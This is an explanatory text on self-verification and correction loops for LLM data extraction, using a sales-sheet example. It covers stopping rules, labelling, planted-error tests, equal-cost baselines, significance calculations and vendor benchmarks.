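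To make a small correction, a system has to locate the error's source. In *ReTAC*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about the position and movement of things in videos. It plans what to look for, collects observations and reasons from them. A verifier checks these three stages in order and stops at the first one that fails. The system then redoes that stage and whatever depends on it, and keeps everything else.

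In one example, the system was asked which of three objects appeared first in a video. It correctly recorded that the table appeared in frame 10, the lamp in frame 4 and the stool in frame 16, but it listed the table first. The verifier passed the plan and the observations but rejected the reasoning, so the system only had to sort the three frame numbers again, without going back to the video.

This kind of repair changed about two-thirds of the answers it was applied to from wrong to right, and fewer than 3% from right to wrong. At least two-thirds were therefore wrong beforehand, far above any likely break-even point. With all three models tested, repairing only the affected parts took fewer model calls than starting over. It also scored higher with two of them and slightly lower with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

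The same approach works for the sales sheet:

| Where the error arose | Example | What to redo | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to text | The strikethrough on the 80 disappeared | Read the cell in the original file, and look for other lost formatting | Headers and unit |
| Reading a cell | 260 for desks instead of 200 | Read that cell again | Everything else |
| Assigning headers | "Q1" covers only one column | Correct the header and relabel the amounts beneath it | The amounts |
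| Applying the unit | The extractor ignored the footnote | Multiply the amounts by 1,000 | The digits and labels |

If the error arose in a header, for example, reading the amounts again adds risk and can't fix the problem.

A correction can also delete a value, and then later rounds have nothing to check. *ReDesign* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk in a system that rebuilds a flat picture of a design as editable text, shapes and layers. After each step, a verifier accepts the result, triggers another attempt or removes the faulty parts. It can remove only parts that come from tools that use generative models, which sometimes invent content. It can't remove text or shapes that a tool has taken directly from the picture, because that information would be lost for good.

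An extraction system could similarly let the verifier reject an amount for lamps that appears nowhere on the sheet, but not delete a row just because the verifier failed to find that row itself. Piccioli and colleagues' program for tax judgments deleted a few valid legal references along with the bad ones. If it had marked the references as doubtful instead, someone could have restored the valid ones.

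ReDesign's verifier also compares each part of the picture with the pieces that replace it, to see whether anything is missing or extra. Checking after every step was faster and more accurate than checking once at the end, because later steps didn't build on early mistakes.

### When to stop

A verifier can accept a wrong correction, so stopping as soon as it accepts the record can leave an error in place. In a stress test, Wu, Shen and colleagues altered the corrector's copy of each problem but not the verifier's. For one billing problem, only four of eight verdicts accepted the correct original answer, 75 dollars. In the corrector's copy, the charge applied every 17 minutes instead of every 10, so the corrector changed the answer to 40 dollars. Six of eight verdicts accepted the new answer.

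Extraction can produce the same situation by accident. If the verifier receives an image of the sales sheet and the corrector receives text without the strikethrough, the corrector is working from an altered copy. The corrector should receive the same original as the verifier.

**The number of rounds needs a limit, and two is a reasonable default.** In the *ReTAC* experiments, allowing a second repair improved the average score of all three models. A third brought a small gain for one model and lower scores for the other two. A company can choose its own limit by counting the values each round fixes and spoils on a sample with known answers, and stopping before the first round that spoils as many as it fixes.

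**A value should change only on new evidence.** For the online chair sales in Q2, new evidence could be a line through the 80 or a row total that adds up only with 60. Another answer from the same model about the same view of the cell doesn't count. If a correction would restore a value the loop has already rejected, and no new evidence supports it, the loop should stop. This rule would have ended most of the repeated switching in VERGE after two rounds instead of five.

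When a loop ends without agreement, returning to an earlier version is better than keeping the last one. In the experiments by Samanta and colleagues, the models had often changed a right answer to a wrong one by the time they ran out of rounds. The same was true when they rejected an answer but couldn't find a wrong step in it. Going back to the original answer in these two situations turned an overall loss into a gain. *Crafter* (2026) describes a system for drawing scientific figures that similarly saves the best version so far and returns to it whenever a round makes the figure worse.

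Wu, Shen and colleagues tested a stricter rule that replaces the old version with a new one only if the new one wins at least five more of the eight verdicts. The rule helped most when the verifier was nearly useless. In one stress test, the verifier, Llama-3-8B, accepted 39% of right solutions and 36% of wrong ones. Before any corrections, 80.3% of the solutions were right. After correction, 79.3% were right under the stricter rule, but only 22.3% were right under a more elaborate method that estimated the verifier's error rates to calculate when to stop, because its estimates were badly off. The stricter rule gives up some improvement when corrections work well. On the 200 mathematics problems, it reached 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for five rounds of unrestricted correction.

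**Mark what remains unresolved.** The *ReTAC* system returns its current answer with the label "UNVERIFIED" if it can't settle a problem within its limit. A record needs a separate entry for this, because null already means that the source has no value. If the loop can't decide between 80 and 60, the field could look like this:

`{"product": "Chairs", "quarter": "Q2", "channel": "Online", "amount_eur": 80000, "status": "unresolved", "alternative_eur": 60000}`

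A program that uses the record can then try both amounts. Total shop sales in Q1 are the same either way, so the program can report them, but it has to wait before reporting whether online sales fell.

The remaining fields should go to a person, starting with those that affect an answer. The reviewer needs the original cell with its headers and footnote, both candidate values and the reason for the disagreement. The program can ask for the reviewer's own reading of the cell before showing the two values, to keep the reviewer from simply approving the model's choice.

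## Testing whether the loop is worth its cost

A loop that reduces extraction errors on one company's invoices can add errors on another's, so a company has to test it on its own documents. People determine the correct values for a sample of documents, and the team compares the extracted values with them before and after the loop runs. The team then compares the loop with other ways of spending the same money.

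### Labelling a sample

The people who label the sample should read the source without seeing any model's output, because that output could bias them toward the extractor's errors. If two people label part of the sample separately, their disagreements show how reliable the labels are. *ORCHID* (2026), which extracts data on materials from published papers, froze a random sample of accepted values before making corrections, so that independent reviewers could check those values against the printed pages.

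Labelling by hand is slow, so benchmark builders often start from models' answers. Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems on the real documents in ExtractBench and provisionally accepted each value they all agreed on. A reviewer settled the rest. With this method, an error that every system makes is recorded as the correct answer, so a test with these labels can't show whether a verifier catches it.

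Even careful labels contain mistakes. For *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of 1,777 documents, people reviewed about 660 fields in 60 documents that earlier checks hadn't flagged, and found six errors. The paper estimates that about 98.5% of the final labels are right. A perfect extractor would then appear to get about 1.5% of fields wrong, so a test using such labels could hardly show the error rate falling from 2% to 1%. To fix this, a reviewer can check the source wherever the label differs from either version of the record, seeing the competing values in random order without being told where each came from.

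The sample also needs to include the difficult fields. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticize a trial that reported 100% accuracy. The model had filled in seven fields, such as the theme, time and place of each article. None of the fields held a numerical result, and a reader could have found all the information in the abstract.

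The team should set its rules for comparing values before it sees any results, and it should test those rules too. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) checked a table parser's output against a second program that shared no code with it. Because the two programs joined broken lines differently, the comparison ignored spaces, so it missed 489 items in which the parser had run words together.

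A faulty scoring rule can also produce a false improvement. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a bug in which the scoring program marks a correct first answer wrong because of its format. When the model repeats the same number in another format, the program accepts it, so the loop appears to have fixed an error.

### Counting what the loop changes

Suppose a team labels 200 sheets like the sales sheet, with 2,400 fields in total, and gets these made-up results:

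| | Right after checking | Wrong after checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before checking | 30 (fixed) | 18 (missed) | 48 |
| Right before checking | 2,346 | 6 (introduced) | 2,352 |
| Total | 2,376 | 24 | 2,400 |

The error rate fell from 2% to 1%. If checking cost €20 more than the single pass, each error removed cost about €0.83, not counting the time people spent on unresolved fields. The team should also log which fields the verifier flagged, to find out why 18 errors were missed. If the verifier accepted them, the team needs a better verifier, but if it flagged them, the team needs a better corrector.

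The count should also include documents that the loop never finishes. In ExtractBench Pro, Zhang and colleagues allowed three hours per document and counted any document that took longer as a failure. Claude Code extracted 61 documents without an error, but that number would drop to 51 with a 30-minute limit.

The team then runs the downstream task on both versions of the record and makes the same table for the answers. A loop that fixes 30 amounts but leaves a swapped quarter label may look good in the first table and poor in the second.

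### Why planted errors are useful and too easy

A good extractor makes few errors, which makes the false acceptance rate hard to measure. If the true rate is 25%, an estimate from the 48 natural errors above could easily be off by 12 percentage points. Planting 300 errors in correct records would reduce that margin to about five points. The false rejection rate has to come from unaltered values.

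Planted errors are often too easy to spot. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) is a clear example, and one of the few benchmarks that score verification by itself; the two LlamaIndex benchmarks score only the finished record. Panda took financial statements from 43 large US companies and changed one number in each altered copy by 0.5% to 20%. Models then judged whether the statements were consistent.

Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 altered statements in the test and flagged none of the 43 clean ones. But raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which looks odd in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, the model caught only 49 of the 62, or 79%.

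Catching every planted error also means little if the verifier flags everything. Seven of the 14 complete model runs flagged every statement, and two more flagged 41 of the 43 clean ones. The prompt probably contributed by telling models to check that items added up to their subtotals, even though the simplified statements left some items out. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added three current assets to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because the total was $35.0 billion.

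A program without a language model checked 15 accounting relationships and caught 52.8% of the altered statements in the full collection, with no false alarms. When it checked 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. These rates don't transfer to extraction, because the task was to compare the statements with each other rather than with a source.

*EngTrace* (2025) uses a good safeguard against verifiers that flag everything. Each judge receives a step from an engineering solution altered to contain a defect and, separately, the original step. The defect counts as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and passes the original.

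The verifier's prompt can also fit the planted errors too closely. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on reasoning with a missing premise. The models found 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the kinds of error. Both prompts had a 20% false alarm rate. With a prompt aimed at omissions, the models found 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound examples. Someone who plants only omissions and tells the verifier to look for omissions will measure a best-case detection rate.

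Planted errors should therefore copy mistakes the extractor has made. On the sales sheet, that could mean recording the struck-out 80, moving "Q1" by one column or deleting the lamps row. A wrong amount should be a plausible misreading, such as 260 for 200. If the verifier still catches a far larger share of planted errors than of natural ones, the share of planted errors caught is only an upper limit on what it will catch in use.

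### Comparisons at equal cost

Most published tests compare a loop with a single extraction. The loop usually wins, but it has also read the source more often and generated more text, and either could have produced the gain. To credit verification, a team has to give the same budget to simpler methods:

| Alternative | What it means if it does as well as the loop |
|---|---|
| A stronger extractor, used once | The money is better spent on the first reading |
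| A second plain extraction, compared by a program | The verifier's questions add nothing to another reading |
| A majority vote over several extractions | Repetition explains the gain |
| Code checks alone | The second model adds nothing to the arithmetic |

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made this kind of comparison on mathematics problems with three small models. One of the methods it tested, Self-Refine, has a model criticize and rewrite its answer three times, which takes seven calls. The fair alternative is to use the same number of generated tokens on fresh attempts and take the most common answer. No method reliably beat this vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own output, the method scored lower than the vote.

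Mirzaei also held the attempts fixed. Either the model picked the best of its eight answers, or a program picked the most common one. On the two benchmarks, the program's picks scored higher by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest, where chance could explain the gap.

In the Reflexion method, a model tries again only if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model in the experiment judged all its answers right, so its loop never ran. A team should record how often its own loop changes anything.

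Majority voting may be a less effective alternative to verification in extraction, where the same misreading often recurs. Some evidence from stronger models also favours verification. *VeriHarness* (2026) tested a verification system on long tasks for AI agents, and none of the alternatives, including majority voting, gave a larger gain for less money. With Claude Opus 4.8, verification cost $3.92 per task, about half the price of a vote, though the paper estimated the voting cost rather than measuring it.

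Whether two methods cost the same depends on which tokens the team counts. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the verifier used as many output tokens per problem as about eight attempts at solving it, but as many total tokens as 19 attempts. Answers that the verifier approved were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a similar share of answers chosen by a vote over eight attempts. The second figure rests on only 35 problems, so the gap could be chance. A verifier of extracted data rereads the source, so input is a large part of its cost. The price per page, including input, is usually the most useful measure.

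A loop has to do better than a more expensive extractor at the same price, and ExtractBench Pro gives figures for that comparison. LlamaIndex's Agentic service got 38 of the 100 documents entirely right at 3.1 cents a page, and its most expensive service got 56 right at 36.6 cents. A loop that added 33 cents a page to the Agentic service would cost about as much as the most expensive one, so it would need to get more than 56 right. Paying more doesn't guarantee better extraction, since a third LlamaIndex service cost 7.5 cents a page and got only 36 right.

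When the verifier is a different model, the comparison should also test that model as the extractor. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) points out that its verifier was 22 percentage points more accurate than the model it was helping, which makes it hard to separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one. Another verifier was as accurate as the original model overall but did harm, because its accuracy fell from 87% to 36% on the questions where its vote decided the result. A team should measure its verifier's accuracy on disputed fields as well as on all fields.

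In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added other models to the *Cross-Context Review* experiment with planted errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the material, and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

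### Could eight more right answers be chance?

In the SpreadsheetAgent ablation, adding verification raised the number of right answers from 160 to 168 out of 912. Both versions answered the same questions, so only the answers that changed carry information about the difference. Let *b* be the number that went from wrong to right and *c* the number that went from right to wrong. If verification makes no difference, each changed answer is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference b − c then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(b + c), which gives the test statistic

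z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, which happens less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With b − c = 8, z is that large only if √(b + c) is at most 4.08, so at most 16 answers can have changed. The table also gives the exact probability of a difference at least this large in either direction, calculated by treating each changed answer as a fair coin toss.

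| Answers changed | Gained | Lost | z | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 2.31 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 19 | 11 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 34 | 26 | 1.03 | 0.37 |

The formula is slightly too generous with such small numbers. By the exact calculation, no more than 12 answers can have changed.

Ren and colleagues report only the totals, and readers would need b and c to tell which row applies. A new sketch changes what the solver reads, so it would be surprising if so few of the 912 answers had changed. If a tenth of them changed, it would take about 5,000 questions to reach 1.96 at the same rate of improvement.

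In Panda's results, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 differed on 41 of 105 statements, and Claude was right on all 41. That gives a z of 6.4, which is a clear difference. In the made-up sample of 2,400 fields, z is (30 − 6) / √36, or 4.0.

### How many fields to label

Before labelling, a team can estimate how many fields it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% level, the approximate number is

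fields = 7.85 × (share fixed + share spoiled) / (share fixed − share spoiled)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 0.84 comes from the 80%. The next table applies the formula to a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%.

| Comparison | Fields fixed | Fields spoiled | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fields before and after | 1.0% | 0% | About 800 |
| Same fields before and after | 1.2% | 0.2% | About 1,100 |
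| Same fields before and after | 1.5% | 0.5% | About 1,600 |
| Different fields for each method | | | About 2,300 for each |

These field counts are minimums, because the formula treats every field as independent. One misread header can make a whole column wrong. With m fields from each document and a correlation of ρ between their results, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many fields, the same quantity used in the formula for correlated votes. With 12 fields per sheet and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1, so the team needs about 2,300 fields instead of 1,100, from just over 190 sheets.

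At the same correlation, labelling 1,400 values per document would require about 141 times as many fields as independent sampling, so labelling a few regions in each of many documents is much more efficient than labelling a few documents completely. At a 2% error rate, the 384 fields in the comparison by Vivekanantha and colleagues would contain about eight errors, far too few to test a verifier.

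### A prospective test with people as verifiers

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for such a test. The study was run within six systematic reviews that were already under way, so the documents weren't chosen to suit the system. In one group, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators judged the errors without knowing which method had produced each value. The study covered 9,341 data elements from 63 published studies.

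| | Claude with human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Incorrect elements | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found time hard to track consistently. Most of the two-point improvement came from a reduction in minor errors. Missing items were the most common error in both groups, so human verification hadn't solved that problem either.

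The published margins of error, about 0.6 points for each accuracy figure, match those calculated by treating all 9,341 elements as independent. The elements came from only 63 studies, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The comparison shows that the assisted process was at least about as accurate as the usual one, but it doesn't show how many errors the human verifiers removed, because it had no group in which Claude worked alone. A team testing a model as verifier could copy the design and add a group in which the extraction model works alone.

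### Commercial loops

Companies that sell verification loops report much larger gains. Reducto's *Introducing Deep Extract* describes a service that extracts data, checks it against the source and extracts again until the result meets a quality threshold. The company says customers' field accuracy has risen from 10–20% with a leading general model to 99–100% with the service. It doesn't report the sample, scoring rules or error counts. The service also divides long documents among several agents, which could explain much of the gain, because a single model often stops before the end of a long list.

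The best evidence for Deep Extract comes from micro1's *LongExtractionBench*, which tested seven systems on 225 documents averaging 358 pages. Deep Extract was the only system to finish them all. On the 61 documents that every system finished, it returned 99.6% of the table rows, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.5. In the rows each system returned, 98.7% of Deep Extract's values were correct, compared with 98.8% of GPT-5.5's. Deep Extract therefore missed fewer rows on these easier documents, but there was no sign that it misread fewer values.

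Reducto's *Deep Extract vs. Frontier Models vs. Humans* calls this benchmark independent, but micro1 discloses that Reducto commissioned it and created the methods for drafting the answer key and grading the systems. Micro1 chose the documents, and its annotators reviewed the key.

The results look very different in benchmarks built by Reducto's competitor LlamaIndex.

| Benchmark | Measure | Reducto Deep Extract | LlamaIndex's best service tested |
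|---|---|---|---|
| LongExtractionBench | Correct values in returned rows | 99.3% | 88.9% |
| ExtractBench | F1 for all values | 90.4% | 95.6% |
| ExtractBench Pro | F1 for all values | 58.4% | 92.7% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the first leaves out missing rows and unfinished documents. LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench* also lists different prices, 34.4 cents a page for Deep Extract and 8.1 cents for LlamaIndex's service. ExtractBench Pro's builders made its documents harder until few pilot systems could extract them perfectly, so its scores are weak evidence of how systems perform on ordinary invoices.

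None of these tests compares Deep Extract with and without its verification step, so they can help a buyer choose a product but can't show how much the loop contributes. Reducto says standard extraction is enough for a handful of fields from a short document. For longer documents, a buyer can run both standard extraction and Deep Extract on a labelled sample and compare the errors removed with the difference in price, though this comparison also includes the effect of dividing the document among agents.
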